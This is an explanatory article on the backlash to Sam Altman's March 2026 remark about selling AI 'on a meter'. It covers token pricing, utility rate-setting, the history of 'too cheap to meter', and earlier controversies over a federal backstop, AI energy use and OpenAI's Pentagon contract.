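# The public backlash to Sam Altman's March 2026 remark about selling intelligence on a meter

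## How AI is sold, and where "too cheap to meter" comes from

On 11 March 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, predicted that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. He was speaking at an infrastructure summit in Washington organised by the asset manager BlackRock. A short clip of the remark spread on X the next day, and many people criticised the remark online. Many who saw the clip thought Altman was putting intelligence behind a paywall.

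Much of the argument that followed depends on how AI companies already charged for their products and on the rules for utilities. For almost two years before the remark, Altman had been talking of intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from the early days of nuclear power that critics of that industry still quote against it.

### Altman and OpenAI

Altman grew up in St. Louis and left Stanford after two years to work on Loopt, a social app for mobile phones. Loopt was one of the first companies funded by Y Combinator, which gives startups money and advice in exchange for a stake. Another company bought Loopt after seven years, and Altman later ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) describes OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab with a mission to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity.

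OpenAI's founders did not expect to sell anything. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in 2025 by the technology business newsletter Stratechery, Altman recalled that they planned to publish research papers. They had no product or business model and did not yet appreciate how expensive the computers would become. That expense led OpenAI to set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 so that it could raise money from investors, including Microsoft.

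OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, though it held only 26% of the shares when the new structure took effect. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's board has eight members, including Altman and Adebayo Ogunlesi. BlackRock bought Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, in 2024.

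Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit and to remove Altman. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company was valued at $852 billion and was losing more money than it made. The filing was a first step towards an initial public offering, in which a company sells shares to the general public. Altman later ruled out an offering in 2026, in an interview reported that September (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). By 1 December, the target was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

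### Tokens, compute and the ways of paying

Language models such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT break text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English: one token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

OpenAI counts the tokens a customer sends (input) and the tokens the model produces (output), and it can charge a different rate for each. Many recent models also produce "reasoning tokens" to work through a problem before they answer. These do not appear in the answer, but the customer pays for them at the output rate, so a two-line reply can cost more than its length suggests.

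Producing tokens takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. A company needs compute to train a model and more of it every time someone uses the model. This makes AI unlike most software, where one more user costs the maker next to nothing. Companies often express compute as the electrical power their data centres draw. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, nearly the output of two large nuclear reactors, at an estimated cost of more than $9 billion. Its revenue was $20 billion, and both its computing power and revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2023.

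OpenAI recovers these costs in several ways. Most people use ChatGPT for free, with usage limits, and since February 2026 some of them have also seen ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, which announced the trial, said free users could turn the ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. By 31 August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and showed ads in 89 countries.

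Altman accepted advertising reluctantly. He told Stratechery in 2025 that he did not much like ads and would rather "charge people a lot of money for a really great automated software engineer".

Other users pay a flat monthly subscription. The cheapest plan, Go, was part of the advertising trial, while the more expensive Plus and Pro plans had no ads. Subscribers know their bill in advance, but the company risks some of them using far more compute than they pay for. Light users in effect subsidise heavy ones, and usage limits restrict the gap between them.

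Metered pricing puts that risk on the customer. OpenAI uses it mainly for developers, who connect their own software to its models through an application programming interface, or API. For example, a company that builds a customer service tool on an OpenAI model pays for the tokens the tool uses. If its customers ask twice as many questions, the company's bill roughly doubles.

None of this was new in March 2026. OpenAI was metering developers more than two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 it let a group of them try GPT-3, an early language model, free of charge, and then announced prices that would apply from 1 October. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen posted the details on Reddit, and The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* (2020) listed them:

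| Plan | Monthly fee | Tokens included | Each further 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use | Not offered |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 6 cents |
| Scale | By negotiation | By negotiation | By negotiation |

This worked like a mobile phone contract, with a monthly allowance and a metered charge for anything beyond it. A developer on the Create plan who used 3 million tokens in a month would have owed $180.

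People have complained about access for as long as these prices have existed. Synced (2020), a publication that covers AI research, reported worries that startups could not afford GPT-3, and The Next Web predicted that the cost would shut out most hobbyists. One investor it quoted, Jay Alammar, expected competitors to emerge eventually with free tiers and lower prices.

### How a public utility works

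A public utility supplies a necessity such as electricity, gas or water, usually over a network that would be wasteful to build twice, so one supplier tends to serve a whole area. In Texas and some other American states, several companies compete to sell electricity, but a single regulated company still runs the local wires. A utility could easily overcharge customers who cannot go elsewhere, so governments control what it may charge and whom it may turn away.

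A utility meter records how much a building uses, in kilowatt-hours for electricity and in gallons or cubic feet for water. The utility multiplies the reading by a rate and normally adds a fixed monthly charge.

Setting the rate is harder. In the United States a state commission usually does this for private electric utilities, after hearings in which consumer advocates and large customers can object. The traditional method begins with the utility's costs:

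allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a utility has $2 billion invested in power stations and wires, and the commission allows a return of 7%. The utility may then plan to collect $140 million a year on top of its costs. The commission divides the total among households, shops and factories and sets a price for each group. It can also refuse to make customers pay for spending it considers imprudent.

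In return for its protected position, the utility has a duty to serve. It must connect anyone in its area who asks and is willing to pay, on the same terms as similar customers, and it cannot refuse to serve a street because the people there use too little to be profitable. It can disconnect people who stop paying, after due notice, although many states forbid this during extreme cold or heat, or where someone in the home depends on medical equipment. Many utilities also offer discounts to people on low incomes.

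Utilities differ in ownership. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, belongs to investors, who expect a profit. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power belongs to the city, and any surplus stays in public hands. Elected officials or their appointed boards generally set a city-owned utility's rates, so unhappy customers can complain to a politician instead of a regulator. Cooperatives, which are common in rural areas, belong to their customers. Investor-owned companies supply most American electricity customers, while public bodies supply most of the country's tap water. All of them use meters, so comparing AI to a utility doesn't specify who would own the supplier, who would set the price or whether anyone would have a right to service.

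### Strauss's prediction and Altman's use of it

In 1954 Lewis Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the American nuclear programme. That year he told a gathering of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. The speech appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock.

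A few days later, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss what he had meant. He compared the electricity of the future to water, which he said was already "too cheap to be metered". Water was not free, but many cities at the time charged households a flat amount because it was cheap enough that measuring each home's use was not worth the trouble.

Power companies disliked the slogan from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium cost almost nothing, someone would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the phrase a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain, and said utilities would gladly take on many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

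Nuclear plants turned out to be expensive to build, and utilities kept metering their customers' electricity. The phrase survived as shorthand for promises about technology that do not come true. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, was still complaining that it had "plagued" the business.

Hintz argued that Strauss meant fusion, which nobody has yet turned into commercial power, rather than fission, which powers today's reactors. Fusion research was secret in 1954, so on this view Strauss could not have named it. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. The speech dealt with fission, and the question on *Meet the Press* was about power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. When Strauss did discuss fusion publicly, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock does accept one part of the industry's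 defence, that Strauss was speaking for himself. Before offering his predictions, Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make any.

Altman took up the phrase despite this record. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* excerpts a May 2024 podcast interview in which he said GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was too expensive to give to free users. He did not know when "intelligence too cheap to meter" would arrive but believed it would, at least for a fairly high level of intelligence.

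By June 2025 he was more confident. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity as robots and automated factories took over the building of data centres. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quoted a bolder line from the same essay: "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." Taken literally, the two forecasts conflict, because suppliers still meter electricity even though it is cheap. Altman seems to have used Strauss's words loosely, to mean "very cheap".

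Altman used the phrase "too cheap to meter" again on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his claim that the industry was "about to deliver on" the promise. As evidence, he said the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold every year for five years, which compounds to a factor of at least 100,000. He also described a programming job that would once have taken an expert days, and that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar's worth of tokens.

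Customers may not spend less when a given task becomes cheaper, because they move to better models as these appear and find more work for them to do. OpenAI similarly warns its developers that a lower price per token does not necessarily mean a lower total cost, because one model may use many more tokens than another on the same job.

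## Three controversies before the remark: government guarantees, energy use and the Pentagon contract

Earlier complaints about OpenAI's prices had been fairly mild. The meter remark drew a much angrier response, probably in part because of events in the previous four months. OpenAI's finance chief had seemed to ask taxpayers to guarantee the company's debts, and Altman had compared the energy used by AI to the food a person eats while growing up. OpenAI had also signed a contract with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted a competitor.

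### The federal backstop

In autumn 2025 OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over eight years. Its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, so investors and lenders would have to supply much of the money.

Lenders charge more interest when they doubt that a borrower will repay. A federal backstop would remove much of that doubt, because the government would cover the lenders' losses if the borrower defaulted. On a $10 billion loan, cutting the interest rate by two percentage points would save the borrower $200 million a year. Taxpayers might pay nothing if the business succeeded, but they could lose billions if it failed.

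The economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman about government backing for accidents, rather than debt, in an interview in front of an audience at the Progress Conference on 17 October 2025. According to the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen noted that the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people worry about them, however safe they may be. He asked whether AI companies would end up in the same position.

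Altman replied that the government is more or less the insurer of last resort for anything that gets "sufficiently huge", as it had been in financial crises and when insurance companies got into trouble. Because he expected AI to have a very large effect on the economy, he said, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort". Unlike with nuclear power, he did not expect the government to write the policies itself. Cowen said he could accept the government as insurer of last resort but feared it would become the insurer of first resort. Altman replied, "I don't want that either."

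On 5 November, the day the podcast came out, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference about how the company might pay for chips. She hoped for funding from a mix of banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments, and mentioned "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make the financing possible. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly."

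Together, the two remarks made it sound as if OpenAI was preparing the public for a bailout. Altman spoke 19 days before Friar and was answering a different question, but Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* presented the remarks as made on the same day.

Both of them retreated quickly. Friar wrote on LinkedIn, also on 5 November, that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that government and business both had a part to play in building up American industry, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier answer of "Exactly".

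Altman followed on 6 November with a long post on X, which CIOL (2025), an Indian technology publication, described. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote. He said that if the company made mistakes it could not fix, it should fail, and others would continue to serve customers. He made an exception for semiconductor factories in the United States, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He also thought governments might build and own computing capacity for their own use and, if so, should keep the gains.

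Altman now said that when he spoke of an insurer of last resort, he had been thinking of catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI. That explanation fits Cowen's question about nuclear accidents better than it fits Altman's answer, because the examples he had given were financial.

The White House also opposed the idea. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The next day, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

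But OpenAI had already asked the government for other kinds of help. Nine days before Friar's interview, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House's science and technology office. He wanted Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI servers and data centres. The owner of a $1 billion data centre that qualified in full would save $350 million in tax. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, such as those producing copper and electrical transformers.

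Unlike a backstop, a tax credit costs the government money whether the company succeeds or fails, and it promises lenders nothing. Altman could therefore truthfully say he did not want guarantees for OpenAI's data centres while his company was asking for public money to help build them. Many people would not have cared much about the difference.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pursued the matter in a letter of 18 November to Sacks and a colleague (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. She also wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres. This overstated Lehane's request, which was for help to the factories and suppliers. The White House did not reply, according to the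 Office of Senator Warren (2026).

In a more careful second letter, sent to Altman on 28 January 2026, Warren (2026) pointed out that he had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but had not rejected them for the AI industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit from any industry-wide scheme. She accused the company of "privatizing profits and socializing losses".

She also estimated whether OpenAI could pay its bills. She assumed that it would earn $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion, which is $300 billion less than its commitments. The estimate is rough because it leaves out revenue before 2028, as well as salaries and all other costs beyond those commitments.

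One of Warren's questions was relevant to the later argument about meters. Altman had said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro subscription because people used it more than expected. Warren asked how much the company would have to charge for unlimited use to break even. Metered pricing would avoid this problem because customers who used more would pay more.

She wanted answers by 13 February, including on whether OpenAI still stood by Lehane's letter. By then both the company and the administration had rejected a backstop for AI companies, but the suspicion remained. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, which reported the meter remark, brought the episode up again.

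### Energy and water in New Delhi

Altman's next controversy began on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, where he was attending the India AI Impact Summit. Anant Goenka, executive director of the *Indian Express* group, interviewed him for the newspaper in front of an audience. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Goenka mentioned a claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times.

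Altman called concern about water use "totally fake" and said the online claim that each query takes 17 gallons was "completely untrue". He said water had once been a real issue because data centres used evaporative cooling, which needs a constant supply of water to replace what evaporates. OpenAI's data centres, he said, had largely moved away from this method.

Altman was right to reject the online claim that a query uses 17 gallons of water. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he put the average at 0.000085 gallons, or about a fifteenth of a teaspoon (quoted in Willison, 2025). The online claim is 200,000 times higher. Even if Altman's number were a thousand times too low, 17 gallons would still be 200 times too high.

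"Totally fake" was too strong for the industry as a whole, though. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited a January report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence. The report found that 56% of the world's data centres still used some form of evaporative cooling, and it forecast that AI's water use would grow by about 130% by 2050. Power stations and chip factories need water too. OpenAI's own site in Abilene, Texas, recirculates its cooling water, but filling the system takes 8 million gallons.

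Altman conceded more on electricity. Ammon News' *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot* quoted him as saying it was fair to worry about energy, "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI. He said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

Altman's argument about energy depends on the difference between training a model, which takes a large amount of electricity once, and answering a query, which takes a little each time. He complained that critics unfairly compare the energy for training a model with what a human needs for "one inference query", meaning one answer, when "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He said a person needs about 20 years of food before becoming smart, and also benefits from the 100 billion people who have ever lived, who learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

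Altman concluded that a fair comparison would leave out training and count only the energy that the model and the person each use to answer a question. Measured that way, he said, AI had "probably" already caught up.

This is plausible for short answers. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or about a third of a watt-hour per minute. That is close to the 0.34 watt-hours Altman had given for an average ChatGPT query, and few people can write several good paragraphs in a minute.

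The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether AI uses too much energy. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write an email doesn't eat less that day, so the electricity is used in addition to the food. The part about evolution is also flawed, because language models learn from text that humans wrote. If the energy used throughout the history of human learning counts toward producing a person, it should count toward producing the model too. And even a very efficient model can strain a power grid if enough people use it, which was the concern Altman had just called fair.

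Many critics objected more to counting a childhood as energy spent on training than to the arithmetic. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings and that technology should "quietly recede into the background". The Gizmodo article *Sam Altman* reported that social media users called the remarks "dystopian" and "antihuman".

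In the Futurism article *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, Landymore argued that the food and fuel people consume at least keep them alive, and he doubted that much of what AI produces was worth its electricity. Measuring energy per answer could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI is good for. Landymore also asked why OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not publish their energy bills and water consumption for AI if the technology was so efficient. That was a fairer challenge, since outsiders had to rely largely on Altman's own number.

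#### How good is the 0.34 watt-hour figure?

Altman did not explain how he had arrived at the figure, define an average query or say which equipment he had counted. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a number but noted that plenty was missing from it. The figure also predated GPT-5 and later models, so it described an older service by the time of the New Delhi interview.

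Estimates of the energy used by a prompt vary greatly depending on what is counted. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but only 0.10 when counting just the active AI chips. The higher figure also includes the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for extra demand, and overheads such as cooling.

In October 2026 Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, tried to put such estimates on a common footing. He collected 134 of them from 13 sources, recorded what each one counted and adjusted them to cover the server and the building's overheads, without idle machines or training. He then took the middle value for each kind of task:

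| Task | Central estimate (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One generated image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

The first row supports Altman. Five estimates for ordinary chat services fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. One was Altman's own, so it isn't independent confirmation, but the range would be the same without it.

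The last row matters more for the future. A coding agent is an AI system that works through a programming job by itself, calling the model many times and rereading its earlier work. One such job takes about 440 times as much energy as a short answer. A smartphone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, so the claim Goenka mentioned was wrong for a chat reply, which uses about 2% of a charge, but it would be an understatement for an agent's task. The agent estimate is weak because it comes from a single analyst's usage records, and no company has published measurements for its agents.

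From these numbers, Bahi also calculated that a billion short answers a day would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, more than a hundred times as much. Training, longer tasks and spare capacity presumably account for most of the difference. Bahi also calculated that if a billion people each gave coding agents ten tasks a day, the tasks would need about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres were expected to use in 2026.

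Multiplying the energy used by a typical query by the number of queries can also underestimate total electricity use. If nine queries use 0.3 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 10, the average is 1.27 watt-hours, more than four times the typical figure. Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled this effect for Australian universities in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. In their model, the most demanding 10% of queries used about 60% of the electricity.

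The analysis also counted the extra model calls that one visible prompt can trigger. Multiplying the energy use of a typical prompt by the number of prompts gave a total about 3.4 times too low for present use, and about 15 times too low in a 2030 scenario with many more agents. These results come from a model with many assumptions, and the companies don't release the data needed to check them. It is unclear how far the criticism applies to Altman, who wrote of "the average query" and may have meant a true average. If so, his figure would have given the right total for June 2025, but not for a year in which people had begun to use agents.

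By March 2026, Altman had a good case that a chat reply uses little energy, but this was little reason to feel reassured about total energy use. He repeated his comparison with humans at the BlackRock summit.

### The Pentagon contract

On 27 February, a week after the New Delhi interview, OpenAI announced a deal to let the US Defense Department use its models on classified military networks. Hours earlier, its rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had turned down a similar agreement. The Trump administration had then said it was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which can keep a company's products out of military work.

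Anthropic had wanted the contract to explicitly bar the Pentagon from using the company's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that decide to strike a target without human oversight. Earlier that week Altman had publicly supported this position, and many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in favour of it. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) describes the anger that followed when OpenAI took the contract anyway.

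OpenAI said it had kept the same two limits by other means. Its contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and named existing laws and department policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also add technical controls, including a classifier, a program that checks each request and blocks any that appear to cross the company's limits. The company might also train its models to resist such requests.

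How much protection this gave depended on whether the contract fixed the rules as they stood in February 2026. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that it did, because naming the laws in the contract protected the company against later changes to them. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, agreed in part. The published wording seemed to hold the department to current interpretations of surveillance law. But the rules on autonomous weapons were largely the department's own policies, which it could change whenever it liked, and nothing in the published section required it to keep them.

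Bullock added that outsiders could not judge the safeguards without seeing the whole contract. OpenAI had released only a small part and said government rules prevented it from publishing the rest because the system was classified.

A separate difficulty was that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning. Companies sell location data from mobile phones and data from fitness apps, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is believed to have bought some. With AI, an agency could combine such records to track the movements of very large numbers of people. The law on this is unclear, so a contract that permits every lawful use might permit it too. According to *The Atlantic*, this was one of the main points on which Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree. Mulligan said that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but that its contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

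Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping AI models in line with human intentions, called the additional restrictions "window dressing" on a contract that allowed all lawful uses. His colleague Boaz Barak took the other side, saying Anthropic had expected too much from contract language. Mulligan likewise argued that usage policies guarantee nothing by themselves, and that OpenAI's technical controls gave it more protection than Anthropic had in its existing military work. This argument has some merit, since a company may never learn that a classified customer has broken a written promise. But the customer and the public had to trust that OpenAI's controls worked, just as they would have to trust the Pentagon to obey a contract.

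Altman answered questions on X on Saturday night and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said he had moved fast to calm the dispute between the military and the AI industry, which he feared might end with the government taking over an AI company or forcing one to accept its terms. He also opposed the action against Anthropic and hoped the department would reverse it.

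Altman told those who thought AI companies should set stricter limits that elected governments had a better claim than technology executives to make such decisions. This is a serious argument, but it would also apply to Anthropic's refusal, and it doesn't explain why he had supported that refusal a few days before.

By Monday evening in the United States, Altman had gone further, writing that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on additions to the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reported two of them. One was to ensure that the Pentagon did not use OpenAI's technology for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the other was to keep intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services.

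These changes addressed much of the complaint about surveillance, especially if the second one also covered the Defense Intelligence Agency. They left unanswered Bullock's objection that the Pentagon could rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. Altman was revising the contract rather than giving it up, so people who opposed any such deal had little reason to be satisfied.

Within days, critics began a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Claude, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. People also covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with hostile chalk messages and left mostly friendly ones outside Anthropic's.

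The App Store ranking shows that Claude was attracting many new users, but not how many people had deleted ChatGPT. Some probably kept both apps, and others may have been curious about a company in the news. Despite any losses, ChatGPT grew over the longer run, from more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Lehane, to more than 1.2 billion a year later.

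## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit on 11 March 2026

Altman was at the summit to talk about building data centres. BlackRock hosted the event with Global Infrastructure Partners, its infrastructure investment business, and the news organisation Semafor. According to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, policymakers, corporate executives and labour leaders attended, and the United States needed roughly $10 trillion of infrastructure investment. The speakers included the governor of Michigan, the US transportation secretary and the chief executive of Chevron. That morning OpenAI had announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions to train more construction workers, and the unions' president spoke later in the day. Many attendees therefore stood to gain if OpenAI built more data centres.

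The interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, had ties to both OpenAI and BlackRock. When he joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, he was chairman and chief executive of GIP and a senior managing director and board member at BlackRock (OpenAI, 2025). During the interview he used "we" for both companies. He mentioned the AI "that we are developing at OpenAI" and said "we're building our own chip", and when Altman praised skilled construction work, he replied that "we at BlackRock share that view". He did not ask Altman about prices or access after the meter remark, and his next question was about how OpenAI's data centres were coming along.

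The fullest record of the conversation is *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, a transcript by the transcription company Rev. It covers about 31 minutes but starts in the middle of one of Altman's answers. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported some of what came before. Altman had said that AI had recently become a "major economic utility", apparently meaning that it was now very useful for work. He also predicted that by late 2028 data centres might contain more thinking capacity than all the world's people.

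### How Altman got to the meter

Ogunlesi first brought up the $110 billion funding round that OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. He said it was four times what the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in the largest public share offering ever, and he relayed a question about what OpenAI was spending the money on.

Altman replied that infrastructure was one of the hardest parts of the business because it was so expensive and OpenAI had to "commit so far in advance". BlackRock later quoted this line on its page about the summit. A large data centre takes a long time to build, so OpenAI has to order chips and power before it knows how many customers it will have. Altman said the company did several things that "look weird" from outside, including spending heavily on infrastructure ahead of revenue. He included advertising among them because it was "maybe not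 the most profitable thing we could do".

Altman said his reason was a belief in "abundance of intelligence". He said that making intelligence "too cheap to meter" was one of the most important things for the future, though he acknowledged that the old energy industry phrase "didn't quite work". He wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" until people stopped thinking about it and everyone could call on as many "geniuses" as they needed. OpenAI was short of compute at the time, and he expected the shortage to continue unless the company changed what it was doing.

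Ogunlesi then recalled that Altman often said "compute is revenues" and asked him to explain. The meter remark was part of Altman's answer about how OpenAI makes money. He began by saying that OpenAI's business, "and I think the business of every other model provider", would amount to selling tokens. Larger models and longer reasoning would cost more. An AI system might work in the background all day or, "if you want to pay less", only when someone needed it. Running a model on one very valuable problem might cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and "someday billions".

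Altman continued, "we see a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In that future, he said, customers would pay for it "on a meter" and could put it to any use they liked.

Altman then described what would happen if demand kept climbing and OpenAI could not keep up. Either the company would have nothing to sell, or "the price gets really high and it kind of goes to rich people". Alternatively, society could make "central planning decisions" about which uses should get the available compute, which he thought "almost always go badly". (Rev quotes him as referring to a limited "impute supply", but Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) has "compute supply", which is clearly what he meant.) He said the best thing was "to just flood the market" by building so much capacity that nobody had to choose.

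To illustrate the argument, suppose the world's data centres can do 100 million jobs a day, and customers want 150 million at the current price. A third of the jobs will not get done. If suppliers raise the price until demand falls to 100 million, mostly customers with less money or less valuable work will drop out. If suppliers keep the price the same, someone has to decide whose jobs go first. Building enough new data centres to meet demand would avoid both outcomes.

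Altman had made a similar case in September 2025, in a post called *Abundant Intelligence*. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World quoted his example that 10 gigawatts of compute might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to tutor every student on earth. He wrote that with limited compute "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize", and since nobody wanted to make that choice, "let's go build".

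Altman's basic economics are sound, since prices rise or somebody rations when demand outgrows supply. But he left out a kind of rationing that already existed. OpenAI limited free use of ChatGPT, so a company was deciding who got how much, without a central planner.

More supply also lowers prices only if it grows faster than demand, and Altman expected demand to keep rising steeply. Even if prices fell, some people might be unable to pay. Electricity is plentiful in most of the United States, yet some households need discounts to afford it. Altman's solution to unequal access was for OpenAI to make and sell more of its product. That may well help, but it also suited a company that needed investors and builders.

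### What the clip left out

On 12 March an X account called Chief Nerd posted the clip with a one-sentence caption. The Poke's *Ultra tech bro Sam Altman wants to put all ‘intelligence’ behind a paywall* (2026) reproduced the post. The caption quoted Altman accurately as far as the word "meter", then ended with a full stop, although he had carried on speaking. People who saw only the quoted words missed:

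- his aim, stated about a minute and a half earlier, of making intelligence "too cheap to meter"
- his prediction that every other AI model provider would also sell tokens
- the range of prices he expected, including cheaper options for people who needed less
- the end of the sentence, about customers using AI for whatever they wanted
- his warning that a shortage would leave AI to the rich
- his conclusion that companies should build enough to flood the market.

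The warning about the rich is the part of the full passage that most changes how the remark reads. Altman wants to avoid high prices and exclusive access, and he plans to sell far more intelligence to far more people. Many viewers thought he was looking forward to a world in which only paying customers could think well.

Some of the missing material would not have helped Altman, though. If a customer can spend a billion dollars on a single problem, a rich company can buy far more intelligence than a household can, even at the same price per token. And even in context, Altman expected people to pay for intelligence according to how much they used.

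Altman had just been talking about every model provider, so the "us" in "from us" could mean the AI industry. Someone who heard only the clip would naturally take it to mean OpenAI, and that may be right, since he went on to worry that "we" might not have enough to sell.

Later in the interview he made clear that he did not expect OpenAI to keep the technology to itself. He compared deep learning, the method behind modern AI, to the transistor, which was hard to discover but which everyone soon understood. He said the basic principles of AI would become so well known that they would "fit on a T-shirt". He thought the United States had the most capable models, but that China led in open-weight models (he called them "open source") and offered the cheapest use of models two generations behind the best.

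Altman expected companies to differ "maybe most of all" in who had the infrastructure and how much of it. This need for infrastructure is a closer parallel with electricity than the meter is. Any engineering student can learn how a power station works, but very few people can afford to build one. If Altman is right, customers may have several suppliers, but all will be companies that can raise enormous sums.

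Altman spoke of abundance and intelligence "too cheap to meter" in answer to the question about spending, before he turned to revenue and made the meter remark. Gizmodo reversed this order when it wrote that he "expanded on" the meter remark with those points, which makes abundance sound like an excuse added afterwards.

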